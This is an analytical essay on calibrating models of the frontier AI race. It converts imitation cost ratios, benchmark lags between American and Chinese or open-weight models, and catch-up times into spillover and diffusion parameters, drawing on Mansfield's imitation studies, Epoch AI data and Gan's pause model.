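Mansfield's imitation cost ratio leaves out projects that never reached the market, for both imitators and innovators, although he and his co-workers did count the cost of uncommercialised research in a separate study of the returns to innovation. If one in three attempts at an innovation succeeds, two in three imitations do, and failures cost as much as successes, then the ratio of cost per success is half the published 0.65, and β in the effort form rises from 0.35 to 0.68. Imitators probably do fail less often,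 because they know it can be done, and if so, the published ratio understates leakage.

Speed has the opposite effect, making leakage look smaller than it is. An imitator in a hurry runs projects in parallel, pays more for staff and repeats work that it could have avoided by waiting. If halving the time raised its costs by half, a ratio of 0.65 would become 0.98, and the effort formula would put β at about 0.02, even though the same amount had leaked. Mansfield's imitators spent at roughly the same rate as the innovators. Followers in an AI race may spend faster, so their cost ratios could be high even if they copied a great deal.

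### What counts as cost

Mansfield's ratio includes the costs of factories and marketing, but most race models stop when a developer reaches a capability. In Mansfield's 1988 data, American firms spent 43 percent of the cost of a new product on work up to the prototype, and 57 percent on tooling, manufacturing and marketing. If imitators saved money only on the work up to the prototype, an overall ratio of 0.65 would mean that this work cost them 19 percent of what it cost the innovator. For this work alone, β in the effort form would be 0.81.

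That is an extreme case, and it combines figures from two different samples. When the Japanese firms used outside technology, they also saved more than half of their costs after the product was developed. The American firms are closer to the extreme case, because outside technology saved them money during development but not in bringing the product to market. A modeller interested in research should therefore look for a ratio of research costs and treat 0.65 as a weak substitute.

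Patents raise a similar problem. The firms estimated that patents had increased the cost of imitating their patented products by a median of 11 percent, and by about 30 percent for drugs. If an AI developer relies on secrecy and its rivals have no patents to invent around, removing the 11 percent increase would lower the ratio from 0.65 to 0.59 and raise β for effort from 0.35 to 0.41. But secrecy may raise imitation costs more than patents do. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

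For AI, it is hard to make sure that both costs cover the same things. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. This is the price of renting the chips for the official training run, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Commentators nevertheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Dividing DeepSeek's figure by OpenAI's gives a cost ratio of about 0.001 and a β for effort of 0.999, which would mean that DeepSeek received practically everything free.

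Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to this comparison in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the same generation, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, the ratio of DeepSeek's training cost to Sonnet's is 0.19. He also guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies. Comparing whole programmes on that basis gives a ratio of 0.33 to 0.50. So the same follower has a β for effort of 0.999, 0.81, or 0.50 to 0.67, depending on what the two costs include.

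Even a fair comparison of training runs overstates leakage, because AI gets cheaper to train for everyone. Amodei estimates that ordinary progress since Claude 3.5 Sonnet would alone have made a similar model three to four times cheaper. Setting k to 0.25 to 0.33 in the formula with k accounts for this, and lowers β from 0.81 to between 0.26 and 0.44. The true β could be higher, since some of that ordinary progress is itself leakage from labs learning from each other's publications. Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China when he gave this estimate.

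### Asking firms about their rivals

Mansfield had already run into the problem of relying on competitors' estimates. In 1985, 50 Japanese and 75 American firms estimated how long American companies took to develop and launch a new product, relative to Japanese companies. In the electrical industry, the American firms put the ratio at 1.03 and the Japanese firms put it at 1.42. For costs, the American firms put the ratio at 1.04 and the Japanese firms at 1.32.

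The firms had fairly precise data on their own times and costs, but executives sometimes had to use their judgement about rivals. Across all six industries, the gap was smaller, at 1.06 against 1.18 for times, and in two of the six the Japanese firms gave the lower estimate. But in the electrical industry, choosing one group of informants over the other changes the ratio by 38 percent.

The cost ratios for 14 of the 48 products in the imitation study depend on the same kind of judgement, since the innovator estimated what a rival would have to spend. Suppose the true average for the products that rivals had imitated was 0.65, and that innovators overestimated the cost of copying the other 14 by 38 percent. The average for all 48 would then be 0.60 instead of 0.65, and β for effort would be 0.40 instead of 0.35. This correction is modest, and much smaller than the effect of choosing a different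 form of spillover. The error could be much larger for AI, because almost every public statement about a rival's costs comes from an interested party.

Mansfield avoided the problem in the 30 matched pairs by asking each firm only about itself. The Japanese advantage remained, but only for products that used outside technology. AI developers rarely publish comparable accounts of their own spending. Until they do, a modeller can at least calculate c twice, once from the leader's account of the follower's costs and once from the follower's own, and convert both values.

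## Choosing a measure of the lag in frontier AI

Developers rarely reveal what they spend, but they announce their models, and outsiders can test them. A lag (L) is therefore much easier to calculate than a cost ratio. It is the time between the leader first reaching a given level of capability and the follower first reaching it.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scores 157.3 points on the general index in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The first American model to score at least as much was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 points on 5 March. Kimi K3 therefore lagged by 133 days, or 4.4 months.

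The lag should be counted from the first model at Kimi K3's level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has almost the same score as Kimi K3 and came out only 49 days before it, but GPT-5.4 Pro came out 12 weeks before Opus 4.8. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that benchmark results taken at face value put Kimi K3 level with American models launched 7 to 49 days earlier. scaling01 doubts that reading, and the lag is indeed much longer on Epoch AI's index.

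### One model, several lags

The choice of test can change the measured lag by a factor of almost four. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability on both short tasks that need one skill and simulated attacks on whole networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own suite of benchmarks.

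The table gives the lags in months of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 from June. The lags in the last row come from applying the calculation above to Epoch AI's scores.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 | Just under 7 |
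| CAISI benchmark suite | About 8 | No figure |
| Epoch AI index | 8.5 | 6.9 |

GLM-5.2 has a longer lag than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index but a shorter one on the other tests, so a modeller could conclude that the lag was growing or shrinking that spring, depending on the test.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored lower on Epoch AI's index than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot had released four days earlier. Kimi K2.6 was only 5.0 months behind the frontier. The lag of the most publicized model may therefore measure one company's position rather than that of the followers as a group.

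Developers can prepare more easily for public benchmarks than for private ones, because anyone can read the public questions. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The analysis set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open one passed each threshold. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months but says this may be too low, citing open models' weaker results on private tests.

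The private figure could be too long or too short. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the score and make the lag look longer. But developers can train on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain without seeing the questions, so the lag in real work may be longer than even the private figure.

The lag also depends on the subject tested. In hacking, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two models in the table. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months is consistent with that warning, though it comes from different tests.

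### Ties and averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were 3.5 months behind the frontier on average, which it reported as about three. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the May 2026 figure of four months is not good evidence that the lag had grown. The October analysis also averaged the lag across capability levels, while the May analysis averaged it across days.

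Both count a statistical tie as catching up. For the May figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's main score has to exceed the closed model's, the lag rises from four months to six. The four-month figure rests on a test that is easy for followers to pass, so it is better as the low end of a range than as a central estimate.

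A strict rule that a lab must match or beat a rival's score can turn a tiny difference in scores into months of lag. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.09 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, though each score is uncertain by about two points either way. Anthropic took 1.8 months to reach GPT-5.2 Pro's level if that counts as a tie, and 4.1 months, with Opus 4.7, if it doesn't. Averaging over several models reduces the effect of such near misses.

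The lag also drops suddenly when a follower releases a better model. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China was 7.1 months behind. The next day Kimi K3 came out and the lag fell to 4.4 months. It then grew by a day every day because no better Chinese model appeared. Lags measured only on release days are therefore lower than the average. A race model that assumes smooth progress needs the average over all days.

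These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* points out that GLM-5.2 matched a 3.4-month-old model but scored 51, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

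The forward-looking lag is unknown until the follower reaches the leader's level. By 1 September 2026, 4.3 months after the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched its score. Averaging only the completed waits leaves out such cases and underestimates the lag. For a race model that starts from today's positions, the backward-looking lag together with today's capability gap (G) is a safer choice.

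### Models that labs hold back

A release date shows when customers could use a model, which may be long after the lab had it working. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, the first Chinese model to beat o3's score on Epoch AI's index, came out 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement. The 13.2-month figure may overstate the lag, because OpenAI could have improved o3 between the announcement and the release.

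Followers also hold models back, so the lag between the labs themselves is the lag between releases, plus the time the leader kept its model to itself, minus the time the follower did. In the Kimi K3 example, if the leader had waited three months and Moonshot one, the lag would rise from 4.4 months to 6.4. Equal delays cancel out. Labs don't publish these delays consistently, so a modeller has to guess them and should say so.

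For open-weight models, the relevant date is when the weights become available. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July but planned to publish its weights at the end of the month, so its expected lag was about half a month longer when counted as an open-weight model than when counted as a Chinese model.

A missing model affects the current gap before it affects the backward-looking lag. Epoch AI's September scores, for example, omit Claude Mythos Preview. Adding it could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models in April, but it wouldn't change Kimi K3's lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed Kimi K3's score in March. It would affect the lag once Chinese models reached Mythos Preview's level.

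### Choosing the leader and the follower

People often confuse three measures of the lag in frontier AI: how far open models trail closed ones, how far Chinese developers trail American ones, and how far the second laboratory trails the first. These lags differed greatly in 2024. According to Epoch AI's comparison of countries, Chinese developers matched GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. Two months later, the American company Meta released the open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, which was on a par with the best closed model.

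Nearly all leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so the first two comparisons involve many of the same models. Yet Epoch AI's average lag since 2023 is 7 months for China, with a range of 4 to 14, compared with 3.5 months for open models in the October 2025 analysis. Some of the difference comes from Meta's models, and some comes from the rules for ties, since the comparison of countries counts two scores as tied only if they are within one point.

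The second laboratory is usually much closer to the frontier than Chinese developers are. The next table shows how many months passed before another laboratory, and then a Chinese developer, reached the score of each record-setting model. It uses Epoch AI's September scores and a strict rule without ties.

| Record-setting model | Second laboratory | First Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.4 | 8.0 |
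| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Average | 2.7 | 6.5 |

The averages leave out later records that no Chinese model had reached by September, so the Chinese average may still rise. Kimi K3 accounts for the last two figures in the Chinese column. It closed gaps that had been open for 7.1 and 5.3 months, although it was only 4.4 months behind at its own capability level. The average lag across capability levels can therefore be longer than the lag of the model that closed the gaps.

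Models of competing firms, such as those of Fudenberg and Koh, require the second laboratory's lag behind the leader. So does the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, whatever their country. Using the Chinese lag in that model would more than double the lead and make the race look safer than it is.

The US–China lag fits models of competing states, such as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. It also fits the scenario that concerns tilmanr and Schaeffer, in which American companies slow down together without a deal with China. The lag between open and closed models suits the question of how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. AISI uses it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can get today's best hacking abilities without safeguards.

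A model of firms may also have to let the leader change. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed five times among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The second laboratory to reach a capability level isn't always American. China's DeepSeek was the first to match OpenAI's o1-mini, 4.3 months after that model came out.

### Why a score gap is not a lag

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reported in October that the gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both can be right, because a 3 percent gap in scores does not correspond to a fixed number of months.

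Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, use the percentage lead of American models over Chinese ones on benchmarks directly as a parameter. They simulate the economies of China and the United States, where the output that AI produces on its own is proportional to an efficiency parameter. They set this parameter at 688 for the United States and 688/(1 + Δ) for China, where Δ is the American lead. The lead averaged 21.7 percent on four tests at the end of 2023 and 3.4 percent a year later, so China's efficiency rises from 565 to 665.

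That 18 percent increase depends heavily on which tests are used. It would be 5 percent with MMMU alone, which combines images and text, and 27 percent with the coding test HumanEval. Qian and Liu also mention Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers and the American lead fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. With those figures, China's efficiency would have risen by about 7 percent.

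The gap in percentage points also shrinks as scores approach the maximum, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose scores follow an S-shaped curve and the follower is always exactly three months behind. If the leader goes from 50 to 98 percent in a year, the follower can go from 27 to 95 percent. The gap falls from 23 points to 3, much like the one in the simulation, while the lag stays at three months.

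In Epoch AI's data for the same year, 2024, the American lead was 9.2 index points at the start and 9.6 at the end, so China did not gain on that scale. But its lag in months fell from nearly ten to under four, because American models had only recently gained those points. Both figures are snapshots, and three weeks into 2025 DeepSeek's R1 cut the lead to 3 points. Still, depending on the measure, a modeller could have reported that the gap nearly vanished, more than halved or stayed the same in 2024.

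The simulation also extrapolates along a curve that Qian and Liu fit through their two averages. The curve implies an American lead of about 0.03 percent for 2025, but China Daily's figure for October 2026 was a hundred times as large.

Unlike percentages, index points have no maximum, but the amount of time a point represents still changes. The frontier has gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for the older type of model that doesn't reason before answering. An 8-point gap therefore equals about 7 months at the newer pace and 16 at the older one.

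If the leader's speed (v) is constant, the gap (G) must equal the speed times the lag (L), or G = vL. A gap of 8 points and a lag of four months imply a speed of 24 points a year, well above the estimate of 14. The stricter lag of six months implies 16. The frontier advanced by about 20 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026, which explains part of the mismatch, but a modeller who takes all three numbers from different analyses will still have an inconsistent model.

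Scores are also a poor measure of productivity. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculates a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' advertised prices. At those prices, the follower's model did about 45 times as much work per dollar. On long tasks, the leader's model can have the advantage. If one model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 96 percent, the first completes a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time and the second about 13 percent.

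### A rule for choosing the lag

The race model should determine who the follower is and which capability to test. Private tests are preferable, and the measure should include at least one. It should count the lag from the first leading AI model at the follower's level, without ties, and average it over days or over several releases. An allowance for unreleased AI models should be added as a separate number, so that readers can replace it with their own guess.

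The range should come from varying these choices. A published confidence interval covers the noise in the scores under one set of rules, and changing the rules can shift the estimate as much as that noise does. For general capability in 2026, a reasonable lag between American and Chinese developers is 6.5 months, with a range of 4 to 10. The low end is close to Kimi K3's lag on its release day. The high end comes from the private benchmarks, which compare open with closed models but gave similar results for Chinese models alone. For the second laboratory, Epoch AI's scores suggest a lag of 2.7 months, with a range of 1 to 4.

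A modeller should report the number together with what it measures, for example "In 2026, Chinese developers were 6.5 months (4 to 10) behind American developers in general capability, counting only released models." If the race model's conclusions change within that range, they depend on the choice of lag.

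## Converting a lag into a catch-up rate

A follower that stays 6.5 months behind the leader could be copying nearly everything or nearly nothing, so converting the lag into a catch-up rate δ requires an equation for the follower's progress. In Gan's model of a pause, the follower gains a from its own research and δG from leakage each month, while the leader gains v.

### The rates that fit a lag

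The leader's progress widens the gap by v a month, and the follower's narrows it by a + δG. If all the speeds are constant, the gap settles where the two are equal:

G = (v − a)/δ

The leader crossed that gap at speed v, so dividing by v gives the lag:

L = (1 − a/v)/δ

At the steady gap, the follower moves as fast as the leader. Its own research supplies a/v of its progress, and leakage supplies the remaining 1 − a/v. This remainder is the diffusion share, and it equals δL. The formula contains only months and a ratio of speeds, so a modeller can use it without deciding what a point of capability represents. However, the leader's speed must be constant on the race model's scale.

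For a lag of four months, the formula gives these rates:

| Own research as a fraction of the leader's speed (a/v) | Diffusion share | δ per month | Months for a disturbance to the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.025 | 28 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, and the lag alone gives no reason to prefer one row over another. It does limit δ to at most 1/L, because own research can't be negative. This ceiling is 0.25 a month for a four-month lag, 0.15 for 6.5 months and 0.37 for the 2.7 months between the first and second laboratories. Reviewers can use it as a quick check. If a model with constant speeds sets δ at 0.5 a month, its steady lag is at most two months, whatever lag the modeller started from.

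The formula's main assumption is that the gap has reached its steady level, and the last column of the table shows how long that takes. The difference between the current gap and the steady gap shrinks by a fraction δ each month, so a follower with a low δ needs years of unchanged conditions before its lag settles. The lag between American and Chinese developers has not been that stable. On Epoch AI's index, it fell from nearly ten months to under four in 2024.

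For a changing lag, the formula needs one more term:

δ = (1 − a/v − dL/dt)/L

Here dL/dt is the change in the lag per month. In 2024 it was about −0.5, and the lag averaged about seven months. If Chinese developers' own research ran at half the leader's speed that year, δ was 0.14 a month, twice what the formula for a steady lag gives. But δ could also have been zero if their own research ran at 1.5 times the leader's speed, so a shrinking lag is no better than a steady one for separating the effect of leakage from that of their own research.

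### Adding a catch-up time

Gan breaks the tie with the catch-up time, T*. The derivation starts from the gap at the moment the leader stops. From then on, the follower's own research removes a fixed amount each month, and leakage removes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. After t months the gap is

(G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

This reaches zero when e^(δt) equals 1 + δG/a. If u stands for δG/a, the ratio of leakage to own research when the leader stops, then

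T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at a + δG, so its lag was G/(a + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

T*/L = (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u

The diffusion share is D = u/(1 + u), and the ratio equals −ln(1 − D)/D, so it depends only on D. The ratio is 1.05 for a share of 10 percent, 1.4 for 50 percent, 2.6 for 90 percent and 4.7 for 99 percent. A modeller who knows both times can calculate their ratio, find the matching share and divide that share by the lag to get δ.

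Gan does this for three lags, each with a catch-up time of 12 months. The table adds the implied δ, and its last column gives the share that the same catch-up time and lag would imply under a different law of leakage.

| Lag in months | T*/L | Diffusion share (Gan) | δ per month | Share if only current research leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 94% | 0.235 | 67% |
| 6 | 2.0 | 80% | 0.133 | 50% |
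| 8 | 1.5 | 58% | 0.073 | 33% |

A longer lag implies less leakage here. The catch-up time is the same in every row, so a longer lag leaves less extra time to explain, and in Gan's model that extra time comes from leakage fading as the gap closes.

The last column applies if the follower receives a fraction of the leader's current results, as in the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, instead of a share of the gap. That leakage ends when the leader stops, so T* is G/a and the diffusion share is 1 − L/T*. Under a third law, the follower receives everything the leader learns, but six months late. A pure copier would then catch a stopped leader in exactly six months, and the ratio would be 1 even though all the copier's progress came from leakage. So the modeller can calculate the diffusion share from the two times only after choosing how leakage works. Gan's choice is reasonable if followers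 can keep learning from a stopped leader's existing models, as they can with distillation.

### Why nobody has measured T*

The waits researchers can observe are not catch-up times in Gan's sense. The first Chinese developer to match GPT-5 took 8.0 months, but American labs meanwhile kept advancing and presumably kept leaking. In a steady race, the time a follower takes to reach the leader's present level equals the lag, whatever the diffusion share. The copying follower in the earlier example covers its 8-point gap in four months if the leader keeps going, but needs about 13 if the leader stops.

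scaling01 describes even the ordinary forward-looking gap, the time a laggard will need to reach today's frontier, as a forecasting exercise that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and the help that new AI gives. T* also depends on what would happen after a stop, and the American labs have not stopped.

Gan shows that if the leader slows to a constant speed, the gap moves towards a new steady value, which comes from putting the lower speed into the steady-gap formula. The follower eventually overtakes if the leader's new speed is below the follower's own research speed; otherwise it never does.

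Suppose the leader in the example halves its speed from 2 points a month to 1. The independent follower, which gains 1.9 points a month from its own research, overtakes in a little over eight months. The copying follower gains only 0.1 a month from its own research, so it never overtakes, and the gap settles at 3.8 points. The leader still loses some safety margin. If it stopped once the gap had settled, the copying follower would draw level in less than 10 months, compared with 13 if the leader had stopped before slowing down.

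### Where the twelve months come from

Gan takes both inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post with proposals for slowing American AI development. The post puts the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives no calculation for either figure. Its writers had spent most of a week on the proposals and describe them as less thought through than their earlier scenario of an international agreement. Both figures appear in an argument that the United States has room to slow down for a while.

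The AI Futures Project's reason for choosing a year is a bigger problem than the lack of a calculation. The project expects China to need longer than its lag because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The 12-month estimate therefore includes a belief about leakage. The inversion only converts that belief into a percentage, so it isn't independent evidence that the diffusion share is high. It can still show whether someone's views are consistent. Under Gan's law, anyone who accepts both the 12 months and the four-to-eight-month lead must also accept a diffusion share between 58 and 94 percent.

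The catch-up time of "approximately a year" is also imprecise. With a six-month lag, a catch-up time of 9 months implies a share of 58 percent, and one of 18 months implies 94 percent. The effect on δ depends on the lag. At a four-month lag, raising the catch-up time from 9 to 18 months increases δ only from 0.21 to 0.25, because δ is already near its ceiling. At an eight-month lag, the same change increases δ from 0.03 to 0.11.

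The lag and the catch-up time should come from the same person or the same body of evidence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates the gap between the two countries' frontier models at roughly two to three months. Combining a 2.5-month lag with the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of one year gives a diffusion share of 99 percent, which would mean that Chinese labs' own research contributes less than a hundredth of their progress. But someone who thinks the lag is that short would probably also expect China to catch up in less than a year.

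The 6.5-month lag recommended above for American and Chinese developers, combined with a 12-month catch-up time, gives a share of 75 percent and a δ of 0.115 a month. Lags of 4 and 10 months, the ends of the range, give a δ of 0.235 and 0.031 a month. This calculation also mixes sources, but the central lag of 6.5 months at least falls inside the AI Futures Project's range for the lead.

### Gan's full calibration

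The formulas so far assume constant speeds. Gan's full model describes a later period in which AI does more and more of the research, so both developers accelerate. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, but it has diminishing returns for research, so research capacity doubles only once a year. Each gain in capability also makes further research more productive. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and 3 to cover the second.

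The follower's own research speeds up in the same way, while leakage still closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Gan sets the follower's starting position and parameters as follows:

1. The follower starts where the leader was six months earlier, at −0.058 on the scale.
2. Its total speed at the start is the leader's speed at that earlier date, 0.0076 a month. The leader itself has by now reached 0.0123.
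3. The split between own research and leakage is whatever makes the follower catch a stopped leader in 12 months.

The resulting δ is 0.106, or 10.6 percent of the gap a month. Leakage then contributes 0.0062 of the follower's initial rate of 0.0076 a month, or 81 percent, and the follower's own research contributes the other 0.0014. Gan labels the 81 percent share as implied by the model and says that the calibration's parameters are "not identified causal estimates".

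The share is 81 percent, almost the same as the 80 percent in the table for a six-month lag, but δ is 0.106 rather than 0.133. Multiplying 0.106 by six months gives only 64 percent, so the rule that the diffusion share equals δL no longer holds. The leader was accelerating while it crossed the gap, and it covered in six months what the follower would need 7.7 months to cover at its present speed. This alone would lower the estimated share to about 62 percent. But the follower's own research more than doubles during the 12 months of catching up, so it must start very low for the catch-up to take that long. This raises the share again, and the two corrections happen to cancel almost exactly.

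A δ of 0.106 therefore belongs in a model that accelerates like Gan's. In a model with constant speeds and a six-month lag, it would give a catch-up time of 9.6 months, which contradicts the 12 months that Gan used to derive it. A constant-speed model should use 0.133. A given diffusion share, by contrast, produces nearly the same catch-up time in both models. With a six-month lag and shares of 61 and 41 percent, the follower catches up in 9.1 and 7.6 months in Gan's full model, and in 9.3 and 7.7 months under the constant-speed formula.

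The assumed pace of AI progress makes little difference. When Gan doubles the period from 18 months to 36 and refits the model, δ comes to 0.112 and the share to 82 percent. Both versions have to reproduce the same judgements of the lag and the catch-up time, which largely determine the answer. Those judgements date from 2026, whereas the modelled race starts when AI automates machine learning engineering. The AI Futures Project's members have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for a similar milestone, and the lag could change before then.

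The calibration also has as many free parameters as facts to fit. It reproduces the lag, the initial speed and the catch-up time perfectly, but it would have done so for almost any catch-up time longer than the lag, so the good fit is no evidence for the model.

### Other ways to separate research from leakage

Evidence about the follower's own research would also work as the second fact, in place of the catch-up time, and the follower's computing power provides some. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Under the model's square-root returns to computing power, a follower with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would reach that pace.

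This looks low beside Amodei's guess that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies. Gan calculates that a follower with half the leader's compute could stay six months behind with no leakage. With a third of the compute it would need a diffusion share of about 18 percent, and with a tenth about 55 percent. A share of 81 percent would require Chinese labs to use their chips much less productively than American ones, or chips to matter less than the model assumes. Either could be true, since the square-root returns are an assumption and a lab can own many chips while using few of them for research. But the comparison gives some reason to think 81 percent is too high.

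The diffusion share can also be estimated from a judgement about what would happen if leakage stopped. With δ at zero, the lag grows by 1 − a/v months every month, which is the diffusion share. Anthropic expects that curbing distillation and the evasion of export controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that took two years from a starting lag of six months, the lag would grow by 0.25 to 0.75 months each month, which implies a share of 25 to 75 percent. This range is too high for leakage as defined here, because stricter export controls would also slow China's own research. Anthropic also has a stake in the question, because it competes with the labs it wants to restrict.

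There are also direct guesses at the split. *America First*, a post written after the release of Kimi K3, uses a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech to quantify what American models contributed to K3. According to the post, it is unclear how confident Leech would be in that estimate.

### Turning waits into a chance of catching up

Models like that of Aghion and colleagues need a hazard rate for complete catch-up, which can come from records of how long imitation took. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that rivals imitated about 60 percent of the patented innovations in the study of 48 products within four years of their introduction. If the hazard h is constant, the fraction imitated after t years is 1 − e^(−ht). Setting this to 0.6 at four years gives

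h = −ln(0.4)/4 = 0.23 a year

At that rate, rivals imitate about 20 percent of new products in the first year and half of them within three years. The estimate is based on a small number of products. If that number was 20, sampling error alone would allow a rate anywhere from 0.11 to 0.41 a year.

Mansfield's later account specifies that the 60 percent refers to successful innovations. This suits a race model, since nobody needs to catch up with a failure. Three other features of the figure need adjusting before it can serve as a leakage parameter:

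- It covers imitation by any rival. If four rivals were equally likely to imitate each product, the rate for one of them would be 0.06 a year.
- The imitators paid for their own development work, so 0.23 corresponds to own research plus leakage, or x + h in Aghion and colleagues' model. A modeller who enters 0.23 as h and then adds x counts the imitators' work twice.
- The four years start when the product goes on sale. If the race model starts the clock when the leader first has the capability in its laboratory, the wait is longer and the hazard lower.

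A constant hazard also means that a rival who has not yet imitated is as likely to do so in the first month as in the fortieth. This assumption is wrong when copying takes a minimum amount of time. If no rival can bring out an imitation within a year, the hazard must be 0.31 a year from the second year on to reach 60 percent after four years. Both versions fit Mansfield's figure, but in a race that lasts 18 months, the follower has a 29 percent chance of catching up under the constant hazard and a 14 percent chance under the delayed one.

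A constant hazard fails in the opposite direction when some advances are much easier to copy than others. Mansfield's data suggest that this is the case, since rivals were more likely to imitate a product within four years if imitation was cheap relative to innovation. Suppose that half of all products have a hazard of 0.6 a year and the other half 0.086. Rivals again imitate 60 percent within four years, but they imitate 27 percent in the first year, and most of the products left after four years are the difficult ones. By the eighth year, rivals have imitated 74 percent, compared with 84 percent under a constant hazard. A modeller who uses the constant rate for a long race will overestimate how often followers eventually catch up.

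It took an average of 6.5 months for a Chinese developer to match each of five record-setting AI models. If the hazard is constant, the estimated catch-up rate is the number of matches divided by the total months waited, which gives 0.15 a month. Including the unfinished wait of 4.3 months for a match to GPT-5.5 Pro lowers the rate to 0.14 a month.

But a constant hazard describes these waits badly. Under a constant hazard, about one gap in seven would close within a month and nearly one in six would last longer than a year, whereas all five waits lasted between 5.3 and 8.0 months. The waits overlap, and Kimi K3 ended two of them on the same day, so they amount to fewer than five independent observations. Even so, waits this regular look more like steady closing or a fixed delay than random closing, and δ is the better parameter for them.

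## Converting citation rates and R&D spillover elasticities

Cost ratios and lags measure how much a follower spends and how long it takes, while patent citations and spillover regressions are attempts to track the knowledge itself. A modeller can use citations to see which way knowledge flows and where it flows fastest, but not to measure how much capability it carries. A regression can provide a spillover coefficient (β) if the modeller knows how much of other firms' research the regression counted.

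### What a citation records

A patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, because they limit what it can claim. Applicants must disclose the earlier work they know about. Caballero and Jaffe (1993) explain in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* that inventors, their attorneys and the patent examiner can all propose citations, and that the examiner makes the final decision. A patent may therefore cite work that its inventor had never seen.

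Inventors often cite their neighbours, but this could be because companies in the same industry cluster together. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) tested this by matching each patent that cited an earlier American one with a control patent from the same technology class and about the same date. It then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the cited patent.

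Excluding self-citations, patents that cited a 1980 patent were two to six times as likely as the controls to come from the original patent's metropolitan area. About 70 percent of the citing patents came from the United States, compared with about 60 percent of the controls.

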